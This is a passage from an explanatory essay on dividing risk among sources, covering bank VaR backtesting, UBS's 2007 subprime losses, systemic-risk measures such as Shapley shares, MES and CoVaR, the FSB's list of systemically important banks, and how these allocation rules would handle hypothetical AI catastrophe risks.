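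The bank also learns quickly whether its estimates are reasonable. Each day it records every desk's profit or loss and compares any loss with the VaR it had forecast, a check called backtesting. Losses should exceed an accurate 99% VaR on two or three days out of 250. Under the Basel rules, a bank with five or more such days can face a higher capital charge, and ten or more count as strong evidence that the model is wrong. The test is crude, because an accurate model has an 11% chance of producing five or more such days, while a model whose VaR is so low that losses exceed it on 2% of days has a 44% chance of producing four or fewer.

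The FRTB extends this to single desks. If a desk's losses exceed its 99% VaR on more than 12 days in a year, or its 97.5% VaR on more than 30, it has to use the regulators' standard formula, which often requires more capital.

Backtesting doesn't check the shares directly. A desk can pass because its own losses match its forecast, even if the model misestimates its correlation with the other desks and therefore its Euler share. Daily records also can't confirm a figure meant to cover losses in 999 years out of 1,000. In 2009 the Basel Committee said the validation of economic capital models was at a very early stage. It described the tests as good at showing whether a model responded to risk but poor at showing whether its total was right.

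Supervisors also put pressure on a bank. They can withdraw its permission to use a model, and the Financial Stability Board wants them to check board minutes for evidence that directors understood the risk appetite and did more than approve managers' proposals.

Finally, the bank holds real capital in a single pool that all its lines share, so an error in dividing the total doesn't by itself leave the bank short. If line 3 loses 60 when its share is 7.1, the rest of the 141.4 is available to cover the difference. A wrong division causes harm more slowly, by encouraging the wrong lines to grow.

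### How UBS's limits missed $50 billion

The Swiss bank UBS had all of these arrangements in 2007, and its limits still failed. UBS explained the failure to its shareholders in April 2008, and the national supervisor's own investigation, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), confirmed that account in all relevant respects. UBS reported 2007 write-downs of $18.7 billion on American subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with poor credit records), according to Risk.net's *UBS admits recent failings in damning report*. By mid-2008 the total had reached about $42.8 billion.

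About half of it, $21.7 billion, came from one kind of investment. A trading desk at UBS bundled mortgage-backed securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pay their investors in a fixed order. The desk sold most of the layers that would absorb the first losses. The top layer, called super senior, would lose money only after all the others had lost everything. It had the highest credit rating, AAA, but paid so little interest that demand for it was weak, so the desk kept it. UBS had $50 billion of these securities when the crisis began.

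The bank's VaR model used the AAA rating and so assigned the securities almost no risk. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that UBS regarded them as "VaR neutral" and left them out of its main internal risk reports. UBS also reported positions net of hedges, and counted some as fully hedged when the hedge covered losses only up to 2% to 4% of the position's value. On a $50 billion position, such a hedge would pay at most $2 billion.

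No allocation rule could have corrected this. If the model shows no loss on a position in any scenario, the position's covariance with the bank's total is zero, and so are its Euler share, its with-without contribution and its Shapley value. Any profit on a share of zero is an infinite return, so the rule for choosing which line to grow would have ranked the super senior securities first. The desk kept adding to them in the first half of 2007, and the fixed-income managers considered asking for higher limits to hold more.

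The limits did work where the model showed risk. UBS's directors had a cautious risk appetite, and the bank repeatedly turned down requests for higher limits and for loans to heavily indebted companies. A cap on the face value of the securities would have limited holdings regardless of the model's risk estimates, but most of the business lines had no such cap. The bank also lent to its own trading desks on the same favourable terms whatever they bought, which made a large holding of low-interest securities profitable. It paid bonuses on gross revenue without formally considering the quality or durability of the earnings, as Swissinfo reported from the account to shareholders.

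According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, another Risk.net article, UBS's own analysts warned of dangers in the subprime market while the CDO and mortgage teams were asking for higher limits. But according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the analysts hadn't expected AAA securities to be affected, and the stress tests were far too optimistic because the bank had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic.

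Backtesting revealed the problem only after the losses had occurred. In the first quarter of 2008, UBS's losses exceeded its VaR on 11 days, when an accurate 99% VaR would be exceeded less than once a quarter on average. The bank responded by removing its American mortgage exposures from the calculation, and its reported VaR fell from SFr665 million to SFr306 million, according to Risk.net's *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*. UBS said that VaR was the wrong tool for securities it couldn't easily sell. That was reasonable, but it left the bank's largest source of loss outside its main risk measure again.

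The losses from the error reduced UBS's capital. In April 2008 its shareholders voted on a plan to raise SFr15 billion by selling new shares. That October the Swiss government put in another SFr6 billion, and the Swiss National Bank agreed to take over up to $60 billion of the bank's illiquid assets.

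## Can the method divide risk among separate firms?

UBS's shareholders paid for most of the bank's error, but the Swiss government and central bank had to step in too. Supervisors worry most about losses that reach beyond a bank's owners, especially when many banks are in trouble at once. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009) explain in *The systemic importance of financial institutions* that a supervisor has to set its rules with the whole financial system in mind but can apply them only to one bank at a time, so it needs a way to divide the system's risk among the banks.

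The earlier formulas apply directly if we treat the banking system as one large bank and each real bank as a business line. But nobody owns all the banks, one bank's profit doesn't pay for another's loss, and one bank's failure can bring down others.

### Shapley shares of the system's risk

The same three economists, at the Bank for International Settlements, built a model of such a system. In Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2010), in *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions*, a common factor and the bank's own luck determine whether a bank defaults, as they do for borrowers in the credit models of the fourth section. A default costs 55% of the bank's liabilities:

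Lᵢ = sᵢ × 0.55 × Iᵢ

Here sᵢ is bank i's share of the system's liabilities, and Iᵢ is 1 if the bank defaults and 0 otherwise. The system's risk is the ES of the total loss over the worst 0.2% of cases. Each bank's share of that risk is its Shapley value, so the shares sum exactly to the total.

They also calculated what are in effect the Euler shares, which sometimes differed greatly from the Shapley shares. One system has five banks with 7% of the liabilities each and five with 13% each. With VaR as the risk measure and a moderate exposure to the common factor, the system loses exactly its VaR only when two large banks fail, so the Euler rule assigns all the risk to the large banks. With a somewhat higher exposure, the VaR equals the loss from four small banks, and the large banks' Euler share drops to zero, while their Shapley share rises from 66% to 72%.

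Euler and Shapley shares differ less with ES, but the difference can still matter. In a system of four equal banks, bank C has the highest default probability (0.62%) and little exposure to the common factor, while bank D has the lowest default probability (0.28%) and the highest exposure. The Euler rule assigns C slightly more of the risk than D, 26% against 25%, because C often fails alone. The Shapley rule assigns C 20% and D 27%. Removing C would lower the system's ES from 18.4 cents per dollar of liabilities to 17.6, and removing D would lower it to 15.3. Tarashev and colleagues conclude that Euler shares are the right premiums for insurance against a systemic crisis, since they equal each bank's expected losses in one. They also conclude that Shapley shares better measure what a bank adds to the risk.

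Their other results concern what makes a bank's share large:

- Size: three big banks hold 40% of the system and a number of identical small banks hold the rest. With 5 small banks, a big bank is 11% larger than a small one and its share of the risk is 25% larger. With 25 small banks, a big bank is between five and six times as large and its share is 18 times as large. The big banks' combined share rises from 43% to 68%, although nothing about them has changed.
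- Common exposure: ten banks' exposure to the common factor rises from 0.3 to 0.7 while ten others stay at 0.5. The first group's share rises from 44% to 60%, and the system's ES from 4.0 to 6.8 cents per dollar.
- Default probability: if every bank's default probability then triples from 0.1% to 0.3%, the system's ES rises to 11.5 cents. The more exposed group accounts for about 3.2 cents of the increase and the other group for about 1.5.

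In *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value*, Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio (2016) prove that the size result holds beyond these examples. Other things equal, a bank's share grows more than in proportion to its size. The 2010 version of the proof assumes that a bank adds no more risk to a large group than to a small one. Large banks take part in more of the extreme losses, so a charge for systemic risk should rise faster than size.

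They then asked how much capital banks would need to bring the system's ES down to a fixed target. When the banks differ only in their common exposure, equal capital requirements take 4% of total assets, requirements that equalise the Shapley shares (relative to size) take 3.8%, and the lowest possible total is 3.78%. But in a system where the small banks have the high common exposure, equalising the shares takes 4.6%, compared with 4.4% under equal requirements and a minimum of 4.3%. Total capital is lowest when another dollar of capital would reduce the system's risk by the same amount at every bank, so a regulator that wants to minimise it needs marginal effects, as a bank does when choosing which line to grow.

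### A tax based on marginal expected shortfall

Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, apply the Euler rule itself to the system. A bank's marginal expected shortfall (MES) is its average loss per dollar when the system as a whole is doing badly:

MESᵢ = E[loss per dollar of bank i | system's loss ≥ VaR]

Multiplied by the banks' sizes, these figures sum to the system's ES.

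Losses harm the rest of the economy mainly when they leave the banks with too little capital to keep lending, so the paper adds a second measure, systemic expected shortfall (SES). A crisis occurs when all the banks' capital, W, falls below a fraction z of all their assets, A. With aᵢ for a bank's assets and wᵢ for its capital,

SESᵢ = E[z aᵢ − wᵢ | W < zA]

which is the bank's average capital shortfall in a crisis. Suppose that z is 8%:

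| Bank | Assets | Capital at 8% | Average capital in a crisis | SES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 600 | 48 | 40 | 8 |
| 3 | 400 | 32 | 50 | −18 |
| System | 2,000 | 160 | 120 | 40 |

The shares sum to the system's average shortfall of 40. Acharya and colleagues prove that a regulator can make banks choose the best level of risk with a two-part tax. The systemic part is the bank's SES multiplied by the probability of a crisis and the cost to the economy of each dollar of shortfall, then divided by the banks' cost of capital. The other part covers the expected cost of insuring the bank's own debts. If a crisis has a probability of 2%, each dollar of shortfall costs the economy two dollars and the cost of capital is 1, the systemic part is 2.0 for bank 1, 0.32 for bank 2 and a credit of 0.72 for bank 3.

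A bank's chief executive can order line 1 to shrink, while a regulator uses a price to get separate banks to shrink. The regulator needs to know the probability of a crisis and each bank's likely losses in one, but not what each bank could invest in. Both are hard to estimate, and the paper's empirical tests cover only the losses.

### CoVaR, which does not add up

Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, start from the individual bank. CoVaR is the VaR of the whole system given that one bank is in distress, and the bank's contribution is the change from its normal state:

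ΔCoVaRᵢ = VaR(L | Lᵢ = VaRᵢ) − VaR(L | Lᵢ = its median)

Treat the three lines of the earlier example as three separate banks. Measured from expected losses, with ES over the worst 2.5% of cases and CoVaR at 99%, the rules give:

| Bank | Stand-alone ES | Shapley share of ES | Euler share (MES × size) | ΔCoVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 233.8 | 196.4 | 214.9 | 302.4 |
| 2 | 140.3 | 97.7 | 99.2 | 232.6 |
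| 3 | 93.5 | 36.5 | 16.5 | 58.2 |
| Sum | 467.6 | 330.6 | 330.6 | 593.2 |
| System's risk | 330.6 | 330.6 | 330.6 | 329.0 |

The ΔCoVaRs sum to 593.2, well above the system's 99% VaR of 329.0. The two need not match, because each ΔCoVaR is conditional on the distress of a different bank. Acharya and colleagues object to ranking banks by ΔCoVaR for the same reason. They also cite a result that, under certain assumptions, CoVaR treats two firms as equally risky if their returns have the same correlation with the market, even if one is much more volatile. In the normal case above, a bank with a standard deviation of 100 and a correlation of 0.5 with the system has a larger Euler share but a smaller ΔCoVaR than a bank with a standard deviation of 40 and a correlation of 0.9.

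That is a good reason not to use CoVaR to divide a total, but Adrian and Brunnermeier designed it for a different purpose. A supervisor deciding whether to rescue a failing bank wants to know how the system fares when that bank is in distress, and doesn't need the results for all banks to add up.

### Separate pools of capital

A crisis in the tax model depends on the banks' total capital, so one bank's surplus cancels another's shortfall. Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi (2013), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk*, make such choices explicit. They set conditions for the risk of a whole system, similar to the coherence properties in the first section, and prove that every measure that meets the conditions works in two steps:

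ρ(L₁, …, Lₙ) = ρ₀(Λ(L₁, …, Lₙ))

The function Λ combines the firms' losses in each scenario into one figure. An ordinary risk measure ρ₀, such as ES, then turns the distribution of that figure into a single number. Any measure built this way can be divided among the firms, and it gives each firm a price for the risk its decisions impose on the others.

The choice of Λ can change the shares a lot. Suppose the tail contains two equally likely scenarios. In one, bank A loses 100 and bank B gains 60. In the other, A loses 20 and B loses 80. If Λ adds up gains and losses, the system's ES is 70, of which A bears 60 and B bears 10. If Λ adds up only the losses, because B's owners won't use their profit to rescue A, the ES is 100, of which A still bears 60 and B bears 40.

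The right version depends on whether healthy banks can take over failing ones. Acharya and colleagues give the example of Barings, a British bank that failed in 1995, when the banking system was well capitalised. The Dutch bank ING bought it and took on its debts, and the failure did little wider damage. In 2008, too many banks were short of capital for such purchases to contain the damage.

### When one failure causes another

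A bank's failure can increase other banks' losses, an effect called contagion. The failed bank may not repay what it borrowed from them. It may have to sell assets quickly, which lowers the prices of similar assets that other banks hold. Depositors may also withdraw money from banks that look similar.

Suppose banks A and B each have an independent 1% chance of a shock that makes them fail, and each failure costs 100. B has lent money to A, so A's failure also brings down B half the time. Over the worst 2% of cases, each bank has an ES of 50 if we count only failures from its own shock, for a total of 100. The system's ES is 124.75.

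ES is subadditive, so the separate figures must be wrong. B's true probability of failing is 1.495%, which gives it an ES of 74.75. A supervisor who looks only at B's own loans misses a third of that ES. This is the same kind of mistake as measuring exchange-rate risk and default risk separately for a foreign-currency loan.

Contagion also makes it harder to decide who should pay. The Euler rule charges A 50 and B 74.75, so B, the bank that suffers from the contagion, pays for all of it. Shapley charges each bank 62.4, because it divides equally any risk that two banks create together. Neither rule charges the full extra 24.75 to A, where the contagion starts, though there is a case for charging B, which chose to lend to A.

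The Euler shares also lose their usual meaning, because the formula assumes that B's losses stay the same when A grows. If A borrowed twice as much from B, B would become more likely to fail. The Shapley method requires only a risk figure for each group of banks, so it can allow for contagion. But someone has to decide what B would have done with the money it lent to A in a group without A. Tarashev and colleagues left contagion out of their 2010 model and acknowledged that it probably has a material effect on banks' shares.

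CoVaR does not identify the direction of contagion between banks. In this example, B fails in 50.5% of the cases in which A fails, and A fails in 34% of the cases in which B fails, even though B's failure never harms A. A shock that hits both banks at once would produce the same kind of pattern.

### Do the measures pick out the right banks?

Acharya and colleagues tested MES on 102 American financial firms. They estimated each firm's MES from its average share-price fall on the worst 5% of market days in the year to June 2007, then compared it with the firm's share return from July 2007 to December 2008. Returns averaged −46%, and firms with higher MES lost more. Volatility and ES, the usual measures of a firm's own risk, explained none of the differences in returns between firms. Leverage, the ratio of a firm's assets to the market value of its shares, explained about four times as much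 as MES.

MES and leverage together ranked Bear Stearns first, followed by Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch, all of which failed or needed a rescue or a buyer. But the weights in this ranking came from a regression on the crisis returns, so a supervisor in June 2007 couldn't have known them. MES alone ranked Freddie Mac 61st and CB Richard Ellis, a property company that survived, fifth. MES was also fairly low for the insurer AIG, which the American authorities rescued because so many other firms had credit derivative contracts with it.

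MES did better against the 2009 stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimated how much capital the largest banks would lack if the economy got worse. MES had a 59.5% correlation with the banks' shortfalls relative to their capital, compared with 31.6% for leverage. But this MES was calculated from data up to March 2009, well into the crisis. The fit was much weaker with data that ended before Lehman failed in September 2008.

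The ranking also depends on which market the data come from. For 40 of the firms, Acharya and colleagues estimated MES again from the prices of credit default swaps, which insure a firm's debt against default. The two rankings had a correlation of only 23%. Acharya and colleagues suggest that swap prices may reflect losses on a firm's assets better than share prices do, or may be distorted because investors expected governments to protect some firms' creditors. The swap-based figures still helped to predict which firms' shares would fall. The basic MES lost predictive power when its data were a few months older, and versions that gave more weight to recent days lost less.

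Some banks, such as the French cooperative group BPCE, have no share price. In *Quantifying Systemic Risk in the Presence of Unlisted Banks*, Dimitrov and van Wijnbergen use swap prices to include such banks and allow for correlated losses.

Adrian and Brunnermeier report that a forward-looking version of CoVaR, calculated from data at the end of 2006, would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that followed in the crisis. In an earlier draft, they claimed more than half for a related quantity. Both tests compare each measure with later estimates of how firms' losses move together, so they don't show that the measure identifies the banks that will fail.

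Tarashev and colleagues partly address uncertainty about which model is right. If a supervisor gives one model a weight of 70% and another 30%, a bank's Shapley share of the combined risk is 70% of its share under the first model plus 30% of its share under the second. The supervisor can therefore hedge between models, and the banks' shares will still add up to the total risk. Combining models doesn't help if they all leave out the same thing.

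### What regulators chose instead

Regulators adopted none of these measures. In November 2011, as the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) recounts, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a first group of banks that needed stricter rules, using a method developed by the Basel Committee. The method scores each bank on 13 indicators in five equally weighted categories:

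| Category | Weight | What the indicators measure |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 20% | Total exposures |
| Interconnectedness | 20% | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, securities issued |
| Substitutability | 20% | Payments, assets held for clients, underwriting, trading volume |
| Complexity | 20% | Privately negotiated derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading or sale |
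| Cross-border activity | 20% | Foreign claims and foreign liabilities |

For each indicator, the bank's score is its percentage of the total for a worldwide sample of large banks, in hundredths of a percentage point. A bank with 3% of the sample's size, 4% of its interconnectedness, 2% of its substitutability, 5% of its complexity and 3.5% of its cross-border activity scores 0.2 × (300 + 400 + 200 + 500 + 350) = 350. The total score determines the surcharge, which is extra capital as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets. Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the list that the FSB published on 25 November 2026:

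| Score | Surcharge | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Goldman Sachs, Crédit Agricole, UBS |
| 130–229 | 1.0% | Bank of Communications, BNY Mellon, BPCE, Deutsche Bank, ING, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto Dominion, Wells Fargo |

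Regulators keep the top band empty to discourage the largest banks from growing. The same 29 banks were on the 2025 list, but BNP Paribas has moved up a band and MUFG has moved down. Gandel (2026), in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, reports that the new surcharges apply from January 2028 and that the Federal Reserve sets its own for American banks. Changes in complexity affected the scores most, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report.

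The Basel Committee preferred indicators because models of systemic importance were at an early stage and it doubted their results were robust. A score based on many indicators was simpler and could cover things that market prices might miss, such as a bank's role in payments. The score is also easier to check, since the Basel Committee (2025) publishes each bank's figures and the sample totals. The tests of MES support this caution. A bank could reasonably object to a capital charge that changed a lot depending on whether the regulator used share prices or swap prices.

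The bands agree with one finding of the models, that charges should rise faster than size. A bank that scores 200 has a capital charge of 1% of its assets. A bank twice as large in every respect scores 400, so its charge is 2% of twice the assets, or four times as much capital.

The score leaves out a bank's probability of failing because it is meant to measure how much damage a failure would do. Credit Suisse was in the lowest band in November 2022, and four months later the Swiss authorities had to arrange its takeover by UBS. The score also ignores common exposure, so two banks of the same size and type get the same score whether they hold the same loans or different ones. In Tarashev and colleagues' model, however, higher common exposure raised a group's share of the risk from 44% to 60%.

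The surcharges also do not divide a total. The scores on each indicator sum to 10,000 across the sample only because each score is a bank's share of the sample's total. If all 13 indicators doubled for every bank in the sample, each bank's score would stay the same.

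## What happens when catastrophes overlap or need two sources at once?

A government that capped the risk of an AI catastrophe would have a total to divide, whereas the bank surcharges don't divide one. The losses would also differ from those of a lending line, which loses a little in many years and a lot in a few, because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The examples below use invented probabilities and losses, mostly for two sources, to show how the allocation rules handle such events.

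### Expected harm needs no allocation rule

Suppose sources A and B each have a 1% chance of causing an accident this year, and each accident would kill a million people, in different places. The expected harm is 10,000 deaths from each source and 20,000 in total. The calculation uses only the rule

E[L₁ + L₂] = E[L₁] + E[L₂]

which holds for every joint distribution. The total is 20,000 whether the accidents are unrelated, always happen together or never do. Tasche points out that a line's Euler contribution to an expected total is just the line's own expected value, so the Euler rule gives the same answer as plain addition. A government could cap expected deaths at 20,000 and give each source a limit of 10,000 without estimating a single correlation, and a change at A would never move B's figure.

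If the total is expected harm, a 1% chance of a million deaths counts as no worse than 10,000 certain deaths. Many people would disagree, because a society can recover from some losses but not others.

The losses from the two accidents also have to be additive. If both accidents would kill the same million people, the second does no further harm. Expected deaths then depend on correlation again, and are 19,900 if the accidents are independent and 10,000 if they always coincide.

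### Correlation can raise one total and lower another

Go back to accidents in different places, and count the loss from each as 1. Let q be the probability that both happen. The probability of at least one accident is then 2% − q. For expected shortfall (ES) at 99%, the worst 1% of cases contain all the years with two accidents, and years with one accident make up the rest:

ES = [2q + (1% − q)] / 1% = 1 + q / 1%

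| How the accidents are related | Probability of both | Expected loss | Probability of at least one | ES at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0% | 0.02 | 2.00% | 1.00 |
| They are independent | 0.01% | 0.02 | 1.99% | 1.01 |
| They coincide half the time | 0.50% | 0.02 | 1.50% | 1.50 |
| They always coincide | 1.00% | 0.02 | 1.00% | 2.00 |

As the correlation between sources rises, the worst losses get larger, but there are also more years with no accident at all. A bank cares about the size of its losses, so its allocation rules assign more capital to a business line that loses money when the others do. A government that wants to avoid even one catastrophe would prefer higher correlation. If it copied the bank's rule, it would assign sources a larger share of the risk for a feature that lowers the chance of any catastrophe.

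Suppose AI companies A and B rely on the same safety method, so their accidents always coincide. An ES charge would encourage one of them to switch to a different method. If their accidents then became independent and each company's own probability stayed at 1%, the probability of at least one accident would rise from 1% to 1.99%. But if using two methods allowed one company to catch the other's mistakes, each company's probability would fall, and the switch could be worth making on either measure.

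Even when ES is the right total, the Euler rule doesn't give a single way to divide it for these accidents, for the same reason as with the two identical sources in the second section. In the independent case, where ES is 1.01, A's share could be anything from 0.01 to 1.00, and B would bear the rest.

### When the loss is the same however it starts

For the worst catastrophes, the number of accidents may not matter. *Total existential risk*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes ranking threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects by how much each adds to the total probability of such a catastrophe. This assumes that the catastrophes differ in probability but hardly in severity, because extinction and permanent collapse are both incalculably worse than a future in which humanity reaches its potential.

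The entry gives two exceptions. First, a catastrophe that created astronomical suffering would be much worse than extinction. Second, some risks are more likely in worlds with good prospects. The entry's example is AI, which adds to the danger but could also help humanity achieve more. Total existential risk includes only the danger. A bank handles the equivalent problem by comparing a business line's profit with its share of the risk, but there is no profit figure to compare with a share of total existential risk.

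If severity is the same in every case, the loss is either 0 or some fixed amount D, so dividing the risk means dividing a probability.

### A catastrophe that needs both sources

Some catastrophes need two causes. EA Forum's *compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change, which may pose a small existential risk by itself but could trigger an AI race by increasing international tensions.

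Suppose source A alone causes the catastrophe with a probability of 1.0%, and B alone with a probability of 0.4%. A further route, with a probability of 0.6%, exists only if both sources do. A might be an AI model that can design a dangerous virus, and B a laboratory that makes whatever its customers order. The three routes are independent and each leads to the same loss D, so the total probability is

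1 − 0.990 × 0.996 × 0.994 = 1.99%

The rules from the third section now give:

| Rule | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 1.00% | 0.40% | 1.40% |
| With-without | 1.59% | 0.99% | 2.58% |
| Shapley | 1.29% | 0.69% | 1.99% |

The stand-alone figures leave out the route to catastrophe that needs both sources, while the with-without contributions count it twice because removing either source eliminates it. Shapley averages the two figures for each source, which gives 1.294% and 0.694% before rounding, so its shares add up to the total.

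This reverses the pattern in the three-line bank, where the stand-alone risks added up to more than the total and the with-without contributions added up to less. Here the combined risk is greater than the sum of the stand-alone risks, as with banks when one failure can cause another, so there is no diversification benefit to share out. The fairness condition called no undercut can't be met either, because it would limit A's charge to 1.00% and B's to 0.40%, while the charges must sum to 1.99%. The game-theory argument for the Euler rule depends on that condition, so it doesn't apply.

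The with-without figures are still useful as prices. If the government charges A 1.59% × D, A pays for all the expected loss that its presence adds, and will withdraw if its benefits are worth less than that. The government collects 2.58% × D from the two sources, which is more than the total expected loss, but a tax doesn't have to equal the harm. The shares of a risk budget, however, do have to add up to the ceiling.

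Shapley shares suit a budget better, but they can hide what the government most needs to know. Compare two extreme cases. In one, a single flaw affects both sources at once, and either source would be enough to cause the catastrophe. In the other, neither source can cause it without the other:

| Case | Total | A alone | B alone | Reduction from stopping only A | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
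| Either source is enough | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Only both together can cause it | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0.5% |

The two cases have the same Shapley shares but need different remedies. In the first, the government has to stop both sources to reduce the risk at all, while in the second it can stop whichever is cheaper to stop. A regulator who saw only the shares might order each source to halve its risk without knowing how this would change the total. The stand-alone and with-without figures differ between the two cases, so it makes sense to publish them with the shares.

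### Why VaR is no help

In the example with three routes, the probability of no catastrophe is 98.01%, so VaR is 0 at 98% and D at 99%. The Euler rule needs VaR to respond smoothly to small changes, but here it doesn't. If A cut its probability from 1.0% to 0.1%, the total would still be 1.10%, so VaR at 99% would still be D. At 98%, increasing A's probability from 1.00% to 1.02% would raise VaR from 0 to D. The rate of change is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so at 99% the rule would allocate nothing to either source, even though VaR is D.

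ES does a little better. At 99% it also stays at D, because the catastrophe makes up all of the worst 1% of cases. At 95% it is 1.99/5 of D, or about 40%, and it moves in proportion to the total probability, so it adds no information beyond that probability.

Insurance has a milder version of the VaR problem. Boonen, Tsanakas and Wüthrich (2016), in *Capital allocation for portfolios with non-linear risk aggregation*, consider an insurer with two independent lines, each averaging one claim a year. If every claim costs 1, the insurer's VaR at 90% is 4, and by symmetry each line's fair charge is 2. A portfolio with 5% of the policies in each line has a 90.5% chance of no claims, so its own VaR is 0, but it is charged 0.2. Boonen and colleagues prove that no division of the total avoids this overcharge.

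### Which assumptions fail

The Euler rule assumes that the sources' losses add, and a capped loss breaks this assumption:

L = min(L₁ + L₂, D)

Tasche dealt with capped losses when he divided the expected loss on one layer of a collateralised debt obligation among the borrowers. UBS held securities of this kind. He found that Euler's theorem still works if the layer's upper and lower limits grow in proportion to the portfolio, for instance if they are set at a fixed percentile of its losses or a fixed multiple of its expected loss. Pesenti, Tsanakas and Millossovich (2018) work out Euler shares for non-linear portfolios of this sort, which can arise when an insurer passes some of its losses to a reinsurer. So the total loss doesn't have to be a plain sum, as long as it doubles when every exposure doubles.

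The loss from a global catastrophe is capped, and the cap doesn't rise with the number of dangerous systems. Suppose A and B are independent, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing the full loss D. The expected loss is 1.99% of D. If A's accident became slightly worse, the expected loss would not rise, because there would be nothing more to destroy. If A's accident became slightly milder, the expected loss would fall at a rate of 0.99% of D, because A's accident happens without B's in 0.99% of years. The same rates apply to B, so the two sources' shares sum to either zero or 1.98% of D, neither of which equals the expected loss.

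A more natural way to scale a source is to scale its probability, since a company that runs twice as many copies of a model has roughly twice the chance of an accident. For two independent sources with a 1% probability each, the total is then 1 − (1 − 0.01u₁)(1 − 0.01u₂), and the Euler rates at the present size (u₁ = u₂ = 1) are 0.99% each. They sum to 1.98%, a negligible 0.01 percentage points below the total. The gap grows with the probabilities. For independent sources at 20% and 30%, the total is 44%, but the rates are 14% and 24%, which sum to 38%.

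With a joint route, the gap is large even when the probabilities are small. Assume that the chance of the joint route is proportional to the size of each source, and ignore the tiny probability that two routes lead to catastrophe in the same year. In percentage points, the total is

f(u₁, u₂) = 1.0u₁ + 0.4u₂ + 0.6u₁u₂

which is 2.0 at full size. The Euler rates are 1.6 for A and 1.0 for B, and they sum to 2.6.

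Another difficulty is that the weights, which scale each source up or down, may have no meaning. A bank can sell a tenth of its loans and keep the rest. A company can serve an AI model to fewer customers, but if it trains a model with half the computing power, it gets a different model, not half of the original. Once it has published a model for anyone to download, it can't reduce the number of copies. The with-without contribution suits a source that can't be scaled, as it does a business line that a bank may close.

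Finally, the Euler formulas for VaR and ES need each line's own losses, which a bank's accounts record. No record could divide the losses from the joint route this way. If the virus that A designed and B made kills a million people, the data contain one loss of a million, with no indication of how much belongs to A. Assigning the joint route to A gives A and B shares of about 1.6% and 0.4%, while assigning it to B gives them 1.0% each. Both divisions add up to the total, and choosing between them requires a judgment about responsibility, which the joint distribution doesn't determine.

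### Averaging over every size

One fix is the Aumann-Shapley rule from the third section, which doesn't require the total to double when the sources do. In the formula above, A's rate at scale λ is 1.0 + 0.6λ, which averages 1.3 as λ goes from 0 to 1, and B's is 0.4 + 0.6λ, which averages 0.7. These shares sum to 2.0 and nearly match the Shapley shares. *To split or not to split* (Tsanakas, 2007) proposes the same rule for convex risk measures, including some under which doubling every exposure doesn't double the risk.

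The rule now depends on how risk behaves at sizes nobody has observed. If copies of A work together, the chance of the joint route might grow with the square of A's size:

f(u₁, u₂) = 1.0u₁ + 0.4u₂ + 0.6u₁²u₂

The total at full size is still 2.0, and the figures for A alone and B alone are unchanged, but the Aumann-Shapley shares change to 1.4 and 0.6. If the joint route is limited by whichever source is smaller, the rates don't exist when both sources are at the same fraction of full size. The dissertation *Game-theoretic approaches to optimal risk sharing* derives a more general rule that works even then. This removes the mathematical obstacle, but someone still has to specify what effect half of A would have.

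Boonen and colleagues find a further problem in insurance, where growth also means something other than scaling every loss. An insurer that doubles a line sells twice as many policies. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation of the line's losses rises by only 41%, and the Euler rates sum to half the total. A disaster that affects all the policies at once does scale with the line. Boonen and colleagues combine the two effects in one model:

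loss of line i = independent claims from uᵢ policies + uᵢ × common shock

In one example, line 1's risk comes mostly from independent claims and line 2's mostly from the common shock. The insurer's total risk is 1.058, which the Aumann-Shapley rule divides into 0.190 for line 1 and 0.868 for line 2. A business with all of line 1 and half of line 2 would have a risk of 0.604 on its own, but the rule charges it 0.624, so it would do better outside the insurer. The rule is also slow to calculate for measures such as expected shortfall, because it needs a simulation inside a simulation.

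Boonen and colleagues solve this by treating the lines as if they scaled. They count half a line as half of every payout, which the insurer could arrange by sharing the contracts with another company, and apply the Euler rule to that simplified portfolio. In the example, the shares become 0.104 and 0.954, and the same business is charged 0.581. They prove that these shares also satisfy no undercut in the real portfolio for standard deviation and ES, but not for VaR. They consider the method suitable for rare catastrophic risks too, where the independent part of the loss can dominate.

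This approach loses the link with return on capital. When doubling the size of every business line doesn't double the risk, no shares can both add up to the total and always show which line to grow. An insurer in this model never lowers its return by growing every line in proportion, so Boonen and colleagues restore a useful signal only by limiting the insurer's capital.

The method could work for rare accidents that kill different people, much as it does for an insurer. But it assumes that losses add, so it can't handle a cap on the total loss or a catastrophe that needs two sources at once. It also defines half a source by assuming that another company could take over half of the payouts, which is impossible for an extinction.

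### Shapley with a causal model

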